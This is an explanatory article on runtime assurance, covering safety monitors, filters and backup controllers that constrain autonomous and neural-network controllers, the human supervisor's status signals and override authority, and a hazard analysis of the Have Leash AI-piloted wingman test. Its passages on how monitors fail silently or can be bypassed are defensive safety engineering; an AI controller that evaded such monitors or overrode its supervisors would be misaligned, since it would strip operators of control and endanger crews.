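# Status information and override authority for human supervisors of autonomous systems with runtime assurance

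## How a safety monitor limits an autonomous controller, and what its human supervisor does

In runtime assurance (RTA), a trusted component monitors a machine's commands during operation and corrects or replaces any that would break a safety limit. Engineers use it on aircraft, cars, spacecraft, walking robots and robot arms, mostly where the control program is too complex to prove safe in advance. The best-known example in service is Auto GCAS, which takes control of an F-16 from its pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

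Most of these machines also have a human supervisor, in the cockpit, at a ground station or behind a steering wheel. The supervisor and the safety software share the work of keeping the machine safe, but the software acts faster than the supervisor can and sometimes against their wishes. Status signals tell the supervisor what state a component is in (active, intervening, off or faulted). Which of these signals does the supervisor need, and when? Should the supervisor be able to take the controls, switch the safety software off or change its limits? The answers depend a good deal on how the safety software works.

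### The controller, the monitor and the backup

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial, describes a control system split into two parts, one designed for performance and the other only for safety. The primary controller normally steers. It can be a human, a conventional program or a neural network, and the design does not rely on it to be safe. The safety monitor checks the machine's state, or the primary controller's command, against the safety limits. A backup controller is available to perform a simpler action that engineers trust, such as braking to a standstill or levelling the wings and climbing. A switch passes one command to the motors or control surfaces. An intervention is any moment at which the monitor changes or replaces the primary controller's command.

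Runtime assurance is attractive mainly because it makes safety easier to prove. Commercial aviation works with failure probabilities as low as one in a billion flight hours, and engineers can rarely demonstrate that level of reliability for a large neural network. With runtime assurance, the most demanding proof concerns the monitor, the backup and the switch, and it stays valid when someone retrains the primary controller. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

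A monitor cannot simply check whether the machine has crossed a limit, because by then it is too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the case of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has broken no rule yet, but no command can save it. They therefore distinguish the constraint set (all states in which the car has not hit the wall) from the safe set (the states from which the car can still avoid the wall for all future time). For a vehicle heading straight at an obstacle the boundary of the safe set has a simple form. With distance d, speed v and maximum braking a, the vehicle is safe as long as

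v² ≤ 2ad.

The monitor is meant to keep the machine inside the safe set. Many times a second, a basic monitor computes the state the machine would reach a moment later under the primary controller's command. If that state is in the safe set, the monitor passes the command through unchanged. Otherwise, it sends the backup controller's command.

Engineers can specify the safe set in advance for a car approaching a wall, but usually not for an aircraft flying over mountains. For the aircraft, the monitor instead simulates the backup manoeuvre from the predicted next state, and accepts the command only if the simulated manoeuvre stays within the limits and ends in a state known to be safe. This method is more flexible, but the prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs. The repeated simulations also give the monitor most of the information it needs to show the supervisor how many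 seconds remain before it intervenes.

### Switching, filtering and latching

The switched design, called Simplex, uses a high-performance controller to operate the system and a high-assurance controller to protect it. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues and to Lui Sha, who brought it to aerospace in 2001 under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". The name "run time assurance" came from a 2013 study at the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

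Simplex has an obvious drawback. The backup is either in control or it isn't, so the machine can lurch, and near the boundary it can flip rapidly between the two controllers. Engineers call this chatter, and it wears out actuators and annoys passengers. One remedy is to blend the two commands as the boundary approaches, an approach related to the shared control that F-16 pilots flew in the Guardrails tests. Another is a safety filter, which adjusts the primary controller's command instead of replacing it outright. The version in the tutorial solves a small optimisation problem at every instant:

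minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to a(x)u + b(x) ≥ 0.

Here u_des is the primary controller's desired command, u is the command sent to the machine, x is the machine's state, and the inequality describes the commands that keep it in the safe set. The filter picks the safe command closest to the desired one. If a drone flew diagonally at a fence, the filter would at first change nothing, then reduce the drone's acceleration towards the fence, then make it brake, while its motion along the fence continued as commanded.

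These designs pose different display problems for the supervisor. In a Simplex system, the display can simply name the active controller. In a filtered system, the primary controller always keeps some control, so the display needs to show how much the filter is changing its commands, using a measure such as the difference between the desired and actual command. A lamp marked "intervening" would not give the supervisor this information, because it would light for a 1% correction as well as a 90% one.

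Designers must also choose when the monitor returns control to the autonomous controller. An unlatched system returns it as soon as the danger condition clears. A latched system keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition is met: a fixed time has passed, the machine has reached a particular configuration, or a human has reviewed the problem and returned control. Some latched systems need a computer reset under human supervision. An unlatched intervention may end before anyone looks at the screen, in which case the supervisor will learn of it only from a persistent message or a log. When a human must release the latch, the supervisor needs to be told, because the machine will stay under backup control until someone notices that it needs to be released.

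The safety monitor can also stop protecting the machine without any visible sign. Hobbs and colleagues describe a failure monitor, which keeps the safety monitor from acting on a dead or stale sensor, and an interlock monitor, which blocks a manoeuvre that would itself do harm, for instance while a robot is physically connected to another. Both are sensible, but they mean that a supervisor who knows only that the safety monitor is switched on does not know whether it would act.

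### What the standards require

The main industry standard is the *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, which the standards body ASTM International published in 2021 as F3269-21. It is intended mainly for drones but can also be used for crewed aircraft and ground systems. In the standard, the primary controller is the "complex function" and the backup is the "recovery function". To comply, the designer must build four components to the level of assurance set by a safety assessment: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and at least one recovery function. The designer must also define the limits, set a trigger threshold inside them, account for every delay from sensor to completed recovery, and ensure that exactly one source of commands is in control at any time. Finally, the designer must determine the system's coverage,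 meaning the operating conditions in which both the monitor and a recovery function work, and keep the aircraft within it.

F3269-21 describes four possible outcomes. The machine may stay within the threshold; cross it, recover and return to the primary controller; cross it and remain safely under the backup; or break the limits because the backup cannot hold it, which counts as failure of the whole system. A supervisor would want to tell these four apart, but none of the standard's 32 numbered requirements concerns informing a human. The closest is a recommendation that a recovery function notify the safety monitor when it cannot supply an output, which is a message between two pieces of equipment. Another requirement obliges the designer to detect and handle component failures but does not mention announcing them.

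The omission is odd because the standard allows a person to serve as the complex function or as a recovery function. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision while it was still a draft, describe an autopilot based on machine learning in which the pilot is the second backup, after an automatic one. They also describe an experimental aircraft whose safety pilot, who watches the system under test and takes control when needed, serves as a "catch-all" recovery. The standard requires a recovery function's output to be available when the function is selected. A computer can meet this requirement by calculating its manoeuvre continuously, but a person can meet it only if warned beforehand. A duty to inform the person therefore arguably follows from the text, though designers would have to infer it themselves. The 2017 edition came a little closer to addressing this by including "human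 response time (if implemented)" in the total recovery time. The 2021 timing requirement covers latency and event sequencing in general and does not single out the human.

ASTM lists the 2021 text as the active edition. Nagarajan and colleagues left special considerations for piloted operations to future work by two ASTM committees. In January 2025, ASTM began drafting a guide to a related problem, failures that arise when separately approved functions are integrated (ASTM, 2025). According to the draft's scope statement, no existing standard describes how to monitor or alert for those failures.

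NASA's guidance has the same gap, because none of its recommendations calls for telling a pilot or operator anything during an operation. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) defines runtime assurance as monitoring plus whatever the monitor triggers, and its examples include a "warning alarm" as well as recovery, failover and shutdown. Its recommendations cover how to specify, verify and integrate the monitor and the backup, and one calls for recording data for analysis after the operation. Brat and Pai describe their collection of recommendations as preliminary and incomplete, and list usage, including complicated rules for switching modes, among the areas that need more work. They checked the recommendations against F3269-21, but that would not have exposed the gap because F3269-21 has it too.

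A manufacturer could satisfy every numbered requirement in F3269-21 without showing the operator any information. The lack of a display requirement is defensible because these documents are about architecture, and cockpit displays have their own rules.

### Three kinds of authority

People in this field use "override" loosely for at least two things a human can do to the machine. The word also tends to obscure something the machine can do to the human.

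In a takeover, the human replaces the primary controller and steers directly. In the machine-learning autopilot that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, the pilot takes over by disengaging the autopilot or taking the yoke. After a takeover, the monitor may continue to check the human's commands exactly as it checked the software's.

Monitor override lets the human cancel a safety monitor's intervention, switch the monitor off or change its limits. Hobbs and colleagues list turning the system off and changing its risk or sensitivity level among the roles a supervisor may have. They also list starting the backup manoeuvre by hand, which uses the protection without weakening it. One reason to provide an off switch is that monitors can act on bad data or produce nuisance activations, which are interventions that the human judges unnecessary or too early. Another is that operators trust a system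 more when they can turn it off. The drawback is that an override works just as well when the human is wrong.

The remaining kind of authority is the monitor's authority over a human who is steering. In its example of ground collision avoidance, an appendix to F3269-21 gives the pilot the same role as an unverified primary controller, the "unassured function", because even a licensed pilot can become disoriented or incapacitated.

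Problems arise when designers grant one of these kinds of authority and the supervisor assumes another. Suppose an operator believes that the monitor is reacting to a faulty sensor. They take over, but the machine still does not follow their commands, because takeover replaces only the primary controller and the monitor still has priority over their commands. The operator needed monitor override. A display that reads "manual control" at that moment correctly shows that the operator has replaced the primary controller, but it misleads them about how much control they have over the machine.

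*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a finer scheme for robots that an AI agent directs. A separate software layer between the agent and the robot checks each action before it starts, watches it while it runs, and can pause it, stop it, return the robot to a safe state or call a human. The scheme defines five authority modes for the human.

| Mode | What the human does | When |
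|---|---|---|
| Approval required | Confirms each action | Before it starts |
| Approval on escalation | Decides only the high-risk cases | When the software refers one |
| Interrupt | Pauses or stops the robot | At any time |
| Takeover | Assumes direct control | While the robot is working |
| Review only | Inspects the record | Afterwards |

The interface in this design shows the current action and its context, the reason for any escalation and the risk involved, and it logs the human's decisions. Each action carries one of six labels: running, paused, escalated, recovering, completed or failed. This is more than either aviation document specifies. The five modes govern the human's authority over the robot's actions, but none lets the human switch the checking layer on or off or adjust its limits. The design has no monitor override, and changes to the limits are made through the policy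 files that configure the layer.

Approval on escalation is meant to disturb the human only when it matters, which depends entirely on the software noticing that something is wrong. In simulations by Qin and colleagues, the layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions but detected only 61.3% of the violations that arose once an action was under way. The second figure does not really measure how good such detectors are, because the researchers set the detection probabilities themselves, at values between 0.3 and 0.9 that average 0.60, and the result came out close to that average. The simulation does illustrate how the supervisor depends on the detector. If a detector misses four violations in ten, a supervisor who waits for escalations will not hear about those four, and would need some independent view of the machine to catch them.

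### Mode awareness and the ranking of alerts

Even a supervisor with full authority can misuse it if they are wrong about what the machine is doing. Mode awareness is the human's correct knowledge of what the automation is doing now and will do next. In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied the loss of mode awareness in airline cockpits, where automation sometimes surprised pilots. Runtime assurance makes mode awareness harder to maintain, because the supervisor has to keep track of two automatic systems and which one is in control.

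Aviation also has a standard way to rank messages by urgency. Under 14 CFR 25.1322, the US certification rule for flight crew alerting on large aeroplanes, a warning requires immediate awareness and an immediate response, a caution requires immediate awareness and a later response, and an advisory requires awareness and may require a later response. Warnings are red, and cautions are amber or yellow.

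An alert's ranking depends on what the crew has to do, which makes interventions hard to classify. After a monitor successfully brakes a drone, the supervisor may have nothing to do, which suggests an advisory, even though the intervention is dramatic. If the monitor fails during uneventful flight, the supervisor can see no change, but the failure probably warrants at least a caution because the human is then the only protection left.

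### A drone flies at a boundary

How much of this authority a human can use comes down to time, and a simple case shows how. A drone flies at 20 m/s straight towards a boundary it must not cross. It can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m.

If a monitor or human takes time t to react, a drone flying at speed v travels a further v × t before braking begins. At 20 m/s, a monitor that reacts in 0.1 s adds 2 m to the 40 m braking distance, so it can leave the primary controller in control until the drone is 42 m from the boundary. If a human needs 2 s to notice an alert, understand it and brake, the drone travels 40 m in that time, so the alert has to come at 80 m. If the human only approves the braking and the monitor then carries it out, both delays count and the request has to go out at 82 m.

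| Speed | Stopping distance | Monitor acts alone | Human brakes | Human approves, monitor brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 3 m | 12.5 m | 13 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 11 m | 30 m | 31 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 42 m | 80 m | 82 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 93 m | 150 m | 153 m |

If the designer keeps the monitor's late threshold and adds an approval step, the screen displays a request to brake when the drone is 42 m from the boundary. The supervisor approves it two seconds later, with 2 m left. The monitor takes another tenth of a second to respond, so the brakes come on at the boundary, with the drone still at full speed. The drone stops 40 m past it. The approval step gives the supervisor formal authority over the intervention, but its only effect here is a delay that causes the violation.

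Requesting approval at 82 m avoids this, but it produces unnecessary requests and shrinks the area in which the drone can fly freely. Between 82 m and 42 m, the primary controller still has two seconds to turn or slow down by itself, and a competent one usually will, which makes the request unnecessary. In a square field 200 m on a side, with the monitor acting alone, the drone can fly at 20 m/s in any direction without triggering anything as long as it stays in a central square 116 m on a side, about a third of the field. With approval requests at 82 m, that square shrinks to 36 m on a side, or 3% of the field. Outside it, a drone flying at that speed straight toward the nearest edge triggers a request.

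Better brakes do not help much. Doubling the braking to 10 m/s² halves the stopping distance to 20 m, but the drone still travels 40 m while the human responds. The monitor could then wait until 22 m to act, but an approval request would still have to go out at 62 m. For a remote supervisor, each half second of radio delay adds another 10 m. Approval requests become workable only at a lower speed or with a slower hazard. At 1 m/s, the drone needs 10 cm to stop, and a request can wait until just over 2 m. A battery that will run low in ten minutes also leaves enough time for approval.

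Software agents can pause for human approval more easily than physical systems can. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys how people control AI agents that work on computers, and finds runtime approval, where the agent stops until a human decides, in 15 production systems. A program can wait hours for permission to delete a file, but a drone keeps moving while it waits. Qin and colleagues note that physical tasks often cannot pause safely without special provision.

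At 20 m/s, the designer has to let the monitor brake without permission and give the human authority at other moments. Before the flight, the supervisor can approve the mission and set the limits. During the approach, the supervisor can receive a message at 82 m that the drone will brake at 42 m unless someone objects. This replaces approval with a veto, since the drone brakes if no one responds, and objecting is a monitor override. After the braking, there is time for the supervisor to decide again. A drone that can hover can hold its position under a latched backup controller until the supervisor has looked at the situation and released it. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, but it can fly a safe circle while it waits, at least until its fuel runs low.

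## Have Leash: the signals and switches in a planned flight test of a neural network pilot

The standards don't specify what a safety monitor should tell its supervisor. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and several partners specified this for a planned flight test called Have Leash. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) listed the messages that the safety software would send to the pilot and the commands that the pilot could send back, then looked for ways these signals could cause harm. Kerianne Hobbs, who led this analysis, also led the tutorial on runtime assurance described above. The team called the test hypothetical and did the analysis before anyone built the system, when they could add a signal just by changing a diagram.

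### The planned flight

Have Leash involves two aircraft. A human pilot flies the lead aircraft through pre-planned manoeuvres. The other aircraft, the wingman, starts some distance away, and a neural network flies it to a set position near the lead and holds it there. Pilots call this task a rejoin. The network learns it in simulation by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards and penalties.

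The wingman stands in for an unmanned aircraft, but it carries at least two people. A safety pilot flies it to the test range and between tests, and can take control at any moment. A test engineer chooses each test and switches the autonomous system on and off. The researchers considered two aircraft that can host experimental controllers: the X-62A, a modified F-16, and a Learjet owned by Calspan.

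Two pieces of safety software protect the flight. The collision filter adjusts the network's commands to keep the wingman a minimum distance from the lead and inside a geofence, a boundary drawn in the airspace. The envelope monitor checks quantities such as speed, angle of attack and g-load. If one of them passes its limit, the monitor switches off the experimental system and hands the aircraft to the safety pilot. The control selector carries out the switch by passing either the filtered commands or the pilot's commands to the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues count the safety pilot as another runtime assurance system, though a nondeterministic one.

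An earlier Air Force test, Have Raider, used a conventional controller for the same task. Its collision avoidance software only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot was the main protection against a collision. In Have Leash, the software would act first and the safety pilot would back it up, so the pilot would need to know much more about what the software was doing.

The layers can also conflict. Suppose the collision filter turns the wingman hard to avoid the lead, and the turn exceeds the envelope monitor's g-limit. The monitor would then transfer control from the filter to the pilot in the middle of the turn, close to another aircraft. The researchers therefore require the filter to work within the envelope monitor's limits. They leave as design questions how hard it would be to build those limits into the filter and how much margin would prevent needless handovers.

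### How the analysis works

Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in how the parts of a system interact, including parts that work as designed. Analysts start from the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw the system as a hierarchy of controllers and controlled processes, with commands running down and feedback running up. For each signal, they ask whether it could cause a hazard by occurring in the wrong situation, failing to occur, coming too early or too late, or lasting too long or stopping too soon. If so, they record an "unsafe control action", write a scenario that could produce it, and set a requirement to prevent it.

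Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, give an example in which nothing breaks. An unmanned aircraft is coming in to land with little fuel left. Its software has no measurement of the crosswind at the landing site, so it estimates the crosswind from the aircraft's sideslip at altitude, decides it is too strong and aborts. The remote operator has a report that the wind on the ground is fine, and the software's feedback does not include its crosswind estimate. The operator expects the aircraft to land and requests another landing when it doesn't, but the software aborts again. The operator has a command that would force a landing, but is slow to use it because nothing explains why the aircraft keeps aborting.

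Specialists from several aviation regulators, NASA and the UN's aviation agency also tried STPA on real systems and wrote recommendations for its use, in a project sponsored by the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

For Have Leash, the researchers named six hazards. The aircraft could come too close to another aircraft or the ground, lose control, leave its permitted airspace, manoeuvre so violently that it injures the pilot or damages itself, lose the test data, or fail to carry out the planned test. Because failing to carry out the test is a hazard, the analysis counts an unnecessary takeover as a safety finding. A display that alarms the pilot for no reason does harm, although less than a collision would.

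### What the crew would see

Four components would report their state to the safety pilot and engineer. The labels are those of the original diagram.

| Signal | Sender | What the crew learns |
|---|---|---|
| W7 | Collision filter | Whether it is active, intervening, off, faulted or suffering a data dropout |
| W8 | Envelope monitor | Whether the pilot or the network has control, and whether the monitoring works |
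| W13 | Neural network | Its current status, an explanation of its plan, and any faults |
| W14 | Control selector | Whose commands it is passing on, and whether the pilot's or the filter's commands have stopped arriving |

The crew would also receive position reports for both aircraft and could look out of the window. Hobbs and colleagues treat looking outside as an independent check on the instruments.

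The researchers say the analysis revealed the need for the last two messages. The envelope monitor already reports who has control, but its report reflects only the command it sent to the selector. If the selector sticks, the two messages will disagree, and the selector's message is the one to trust.

The network's explanation of its plan is the only item in the table about what the system will do next, which is half of mode awareness. It is also the hardest item to supply, because a network trained this way turns the current situation into the next command and may not contain a plan to display. The analysis does not specify what form the explanation should take, but a designer could instead simulate the network's commands a few seconds ahead and draw the predicted path.

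Like a plain "intervening" lamp, the collision filter's status fails to show the size of the correction. The aircraft's data recorder stores the filter's inputs and outputs, so engineers could calculate the size after the flight. The software could just as easily calculate it during the flight and show it to the pilot.

### What the crew could command

| Command | Who sends it | Route |
|---|---|---|
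| Take control | Safety pilot | To the envelope monitor (W9), which instructs the selector (W6) |
| Fly the aircraft | Safety pilot | Straight to the selector (W5) |
| Switch the collision filter on or off, set its risk level, change its limits | Safety pilot or engineer | To the filter (W12) |
| Change the network's settings | Safety pilot or engineer | To the network (W15) |

People on the ground, in the lead aircraft or in the wingman can also stop the test at any time.

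When the pilot takes over from the network in Have Leash, the pilot's commands go straight to the selector without passing through the collision filter. This avoids the problem of an operator taking over while the monitor still has priority. However, the pilot loses automatic collision protection when the lead may be very near. This tradeoff makes sense in a test where the filter is itself being tested and the safety pilot has final authority.

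The pilot also sends commands to the selector continuously, even while the network is flying, so that a usable command is ready whenever the selector switches. F3269-21 requires any recovery function to have such a command ready, and sending commands continuously is one of the few practical ways for a person to comply.

Monitor override runs through W12. Hobbs and colleagues do not define the "risk level" that the crew can set, but the mathematics of the filter suggests what it could be. For each limit, the filter tracks a margin h, which is positive while the aircraft is safe, and allows only commands that satisfy

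ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a function that the designer chooses. In a simplified case, h is the distance to a boundary and α(h) = γh, so the aircraft may approach the boundary no faster than γh. With γ at 0.1 per second, an aircraft closing at 100 feet per second meets the filter 1,000 feet from the boundary. With γ at 0.5, it meets the filter at 200 feet.

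A crew member who raised γ from the lower of those values to the higher would gain room for the test but lose 800 feet of warning. The pilot would also need to know the setting to judge the filter, because a lack of intervention at 500 feet is correct under one setting and a failure under the other. Both the pilot and the engineer can change the settings, but the filter's status message does not include the current ones.

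The crew would need to enter new geofence boundaries during the flight as conditions on the range changed, and an error in units or format could put a boundary in the wrong place. The researchers therefore called for an interface that makes the units obvious and checks whether the values are reasonable. The interface must also check that the wingman starts a test far enough from the boundary and from the lead for the filter to work. The team debated whether the filter should make this check and decided that the interface should, before the new values reach the filter. The crew may change the geofence only while the safety pilot is flying, and must get an immediate alert if the change is not feasible.

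### What happens when something fails

Most faults in the safety software give control to the pilot. The selector and the envelope monitor each default to the pilot if they have a fault, and the selector also does so if the filter's commands stop arriving. If an error keeps the filter from correcting the network's commands, the filter must alert the pilot and send the selector an error signal, which automatically switches control to the pilot. The filter must also report itself as failed if its input data look unreasonable.

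If the neural network stops sending commands, the filter continues from the last one it received, or tells the aircraft to maintain its current manoeuvre if it never received any. The pilot gets a message. The filter can still prevent a collision, but it has no information about where the aircraft is supposed to go, and an old turn command soon becomes inappropriate beside another aircraft. The message therefore has to prompt the takeover, which happens automatically after the other faults.

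Defaulting to the pilot is reasonable when the pilot is on board, in daylight and clear weather, with a hand near the stick. It would not work for the unmanned aircraft that the wingman represents. That aircraft's main default would need to be something like the options suggested in the analysis for when the wingman loses track of the lead: holding the current path, circling, returning to base or flying to a distant point.

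Even a pilot on board may fail. The researchers list distraction, overload, disorientation and loss of consciousness from g-forces among the possible causes of an accident. They ask safety pilots to judge their own health before the flight and to end the test early if they suspect a problem. An unconscious pilot cannot end the test, and a fault would then transfer control from the filter to someone who can't fly the aircraft. The second person on board is the remaining protection, provided that person has controls and knows what has happened.

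#### When no safe command exists

Sometimes the filter will find no command that satisfies all its limits, for example when the lead is ahead and the geofence is to one side, or when the wingman is already closing too fast. The filter "should" alert the pilot when this happens, although most of the analysis's other requirements use the stronger "shall".

By then the alert is late. If the wingman is 500 feet from the lead and closing at 100 feet per second, the pilot has five seconds to understand the alert and manoeuvre out of the way. The analysis sets no minimum warning time. The filter already calculates its margin, so it could report when the margin is shrinking and warn the pilot before the last safe command disappears.

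#### Switching the filter back on

Before the crew turns the collision filter back on during a flight, the interface must check whether the aircraft is already breaking the separation or geofence limit, and alert the crew if it is. The mathematical guarantee holds only for an aircraft that starts in a safe state. If the aircraft is outside the limits when the filter is switched on, the filter may have no safe command to give.

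The check as written is a little too weak, because it tests only whether the aircraft has broken a limit, not whether it is still in the safe set. In a level turn at speed V and bank angle φ, an aircraft's turning radius is V²/(g tan φ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 180 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 1.9 kilometres. An aircraft limited to that bank and heading straight for the fence from one kilometre away will cross it, even though it has not yet broken a limit. The check at the start of a flight test covers this case, because it determines whether the filter could still prevent a violation. That check should also apply each time someone switches the filter back on.

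#### Limits that the filter does not protect

The researchers also listed several "soft safety constraints", which are desirable but which the filter does not enforce. Within 500 feet of the lead, the wingman should keep its nose at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail and fly no higher than the lead. Between 300 and 100 feet, it should close at less than 10 feet per second. It should also stay at least 50 feet from the lead's jet wash, the disturbed air along the lead's path over the past minute.

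The network is penalized in training for violating these constraints, but this doesn't guarantee that it will satisfy them in flight. If it flew the wingman into the jet wash, the filter could correctly report that it was active and had no reason to intervene, so a pilot would be wrong to take "active" to mean "safe". Under the analysis, the safety pilot must therefore know which constraints the filter ignores, and may intervene at their own discretion.

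The altitude constraint exists partly to help the safety pilot supervise. When the wingman climbs above the lead near the end of a rejoin, the safety pilot can lose sight of the lead. The pilot then lacks the independent view that the backup depends on, even if the network is flying well within the collision limits. The pilot must take over if the lead stays out of sight long enough for a collision to become possible.

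Pilots who don't know where the software will act may also take over too early, while it is still working properly, and spoil the test. The briefing before each test must therefore cover the limits of both the filter and the envelope monitor. The filter must also intervene only when necessary. The researchers leave the acceptable rates of missed and false interventions to be set during design.

### Wrong status and missing status

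Hobbs and colleagues work out how a bad message about the envelope monitor's status would affect the pilot. They describe the monitor as "engaged" or "disengaged", and their scenarios make sense only if "engaged" means that the monitor has tripped and given the pilot control of the aircraft.

| What the pilot sees | The pilot actually has control | The network actually has control |
|---|---|---|
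| The wrong status | The pilot doesn't know to fly, and the aircraft may start to lose control | The pilot tries to take control needlessly, spoils the test, and may be alarmed |
| No status | The pilot doesn't know to fly, and the aircraft may start to lose control | The pilot is unsure whether anything is flying the aircraft and may call off the flight |

Errors in the middle column can result in the loss of the aircraft, while those in the right-hand column mostly waste the test. A designer who can't exclude every error should therefore favour errors that make the pilot take over unnecessarily. If the display loses the signal, it should show an instruction for the pilot to fly, as a blank or frozen display would be much worse.

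The word "engaged" is a hazard. The analysis uses it for a monitor that has tripped, but on most equipment it would suggest a monitor that is switched on and working. A pilot who read it that way would leave the controls alone just when the aircraft needed flying. "Pilot has control" is longer but much harder to misread.

The remedy in the analysis is limited. The monitor must report the correct status, and if it reports a wrong one, the crew must try to correct the error or follow a contingency plan. The crew can do neither until someone notices the error. The envelope monitor and the selector already both report who has control, so software could compare the two messages and raise an alert when they disagree, but the analysis does not include this requirement.

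### If the envelope monitor fails

A weak point of the pilot's takeover is that it relies on one piece of safety software, the envelope monitor, to take control from the others. The pilot's switch leads to the envelope monitor. The selector receives the pilot's stick commands directly but does not use them until the monitor signals it to change over.

If the envelope monitor detects its own fault, it switches to the pilot and reports the fault, as it should. The design is vulnerable to faults that the monitor doesn't detect.

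If the monitor freezes while it is selecting the network, the pilot's switch has no effect, and the monitor's status may still read as healthy. The selector's message would show that the network still has control, so the pilot could at least see that the takeover had failed.

The selector hands control to the pilot when the filter stops sending commands, but no specific requirement makes it do the same when the envelope monitor goes silent. The selector's alert covers missing commands from the pilot and the filter, but not a silent monitor. A broken connection between the pilot's switch and the monitor would be just as bad, because the monitor would still be working but would not receive the pilot's request for control. Hobbs and colleagues suggest two to four redundant paths for the stick commands but none for the switch, although the stick does nothing until the switch has worked.

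The engineer might also be able to give the pilot control by turning off the collision filter. If that stopped the filter's output, the selector would detect the loss and switch to the pilot. But "off" could also mean that the network's commands pass through unfiltered, which would remove the collision protection and leave the network flying. The analysis does not specify which meaning applies. The engineer can also deactivate the whole autonomous system through the crew's interface. The researchers left that interface out of their diagram for simplicity, so it is unclear whether this route also depends on the envelope monitor.

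### The signals without a hazard table

The appendix would be the place to catch such problems, but it covers the signals unevenly. It has hazard tables for the signals that carry commands and aircraft state (W1 to W6) and for the envelope monitor's status (W8). The selector's message (W14) gets one sentence. The collision filter's status (W7), the takeover switch (W9) and the filter's settings (W12) have no table. The messages from the lead aircraft to the wingman have twelve tables with 42 requirements, covering details as minor as the lead's power lever position.

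The researchers describe the tables as work in progress and address some of the missing material elsewhere. The table for W6 covers an envelope monitor that fails to pass on the pilot's command, and the table for W2 contains the check before the filter goes back on. The main text also has an error that could confuse anyone building from it. It sends the filter's fault message to the pilot through W12 instead of W7, but in the list of signals W12 runs from the crew to the filter.

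The following two entries illustrate what the missing tables might contain. They use the form of the original analysis, but neither comes from it.

| Unsafe control action | Scenario | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| **W7:** The collision filter provides the status "active" when it has stopped checking commands, resulting in loss of safe separation or exit from the permitted airspace. | The filter's calculation freezes, but a separate process keeps sending the last good status. | Each status message shall carry a counter that only the filter's calculation can advance. If the counter stops, the display shall show a fault and the selector shall give control to the pilot. |
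| **W9:** The pilot's switch command does not take effect when the pilot needs control, resulting in loss of safe separation or loss of control. | The envelope monitor has frozen or gone silent, or the connection from the switch has broken. | The switch shall have a second connection, directly to the selector. The selector shall give control to the pilot if either connection requests it or if the envelope monitor goes silent. |

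The second connection would add another way for a stray signal to end a test. That risk is worth accepting in a flight test, since the pilot is ready to fly and the usual consequence is a repeated test. The connection would not remove every shared weakness, because the envelope monitor and the selector are both part of the variable stability system on both candidate aircraft.

A table for W12 would have to account for two people sharing one control. The engineer might turn the filter off between tests to change a setting and forget to turn it back on, while the safety pilot assumes it is on. The status message would show "off", but the pilot might not look at it. It would be sensible to require the interface to block any test with the filter off unless both people had confirmed it.

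### What came after the analysis

The team next addressed certification of the same design in *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023). The paper presents an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence attached to each step. The team worked through two sections of the US military's airworthiness criteria and found two criteria that would be impractical to meet by checking a neural network directly. Their argument relies on the filter to meet these criteria instead, but it meets one only in part because the filter prevents only the hazards it was designed for. The argument calls for 51 pieces of evidence, largely mathematical analysis, simulation and expert review.

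Two parts of the assurance case concern authority. Its safety claim covers the time the aircraft is under the "uninterrupted control" of the network and the filter. Each takeover therefore ends the guarantee, and someone has to make sure the aircraft is in a safe state before handing it back. The design also gains a command component that configures the network and the filter, and Rowanhill and colleagues class its functions as safety-critical. That is a good reason to add the missing hazard table for the filter settings. The paper leaves out the argument about faults, on the grounds that standard methods can handle it, and does not cover pilot displays or takeover.

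There appears to be no published report that Have Leash flew, though several of its parts have flown separately. According to AFRL, AI agents piloted the X-62A on 12 test flights in December 2022. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reported that machine-learning agents flew the X-62A against a crewed F-16 in 2023 and came as close as 2,000 feet. That is four times the distance at which Have Leash's soft constraints begin.

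The filter took longer. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, including Hobbs, put a collision filter around a neural network in a detailed simulation of the X-62A. The filter steered the aircraft clear of another one but did not formally enforce the aircraft's other limits, such as g-load and angle of attack. The researchers tuned it by hand to stay within those limits, which leaves the conflict between filter and envelope monitor unsolved. A related filter flew on the X-62A in September 2024, with a human pilot in place of the network. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), Singletary, Cohen and colleagues say they believe it was the first of its kind on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft, which suggests that the Have Leash filter had not flown by then.

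The best evidence on the status signals comes from a different aircraft, the uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie. Machine-learning agents first flew it on 25 July 2023, in a three-hour flight described in ASDNews' *AFRL AI Agents Successfully Pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie Uncrewed Jet Aircraft* (2023). The test team had applied STPA before the flight, treating the agent as a black box that could do anything at any time. The remote pilot could disable the agent whenever necessary, and both the aircraft and the agent had automatic cut-outs. Bowers and Thomas report that the remote pilot had no direct indication of the agent's status or actions. The display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but this "did not always mean the agent was in control", possibly because the agent had to request control and the flight computer had to consent.

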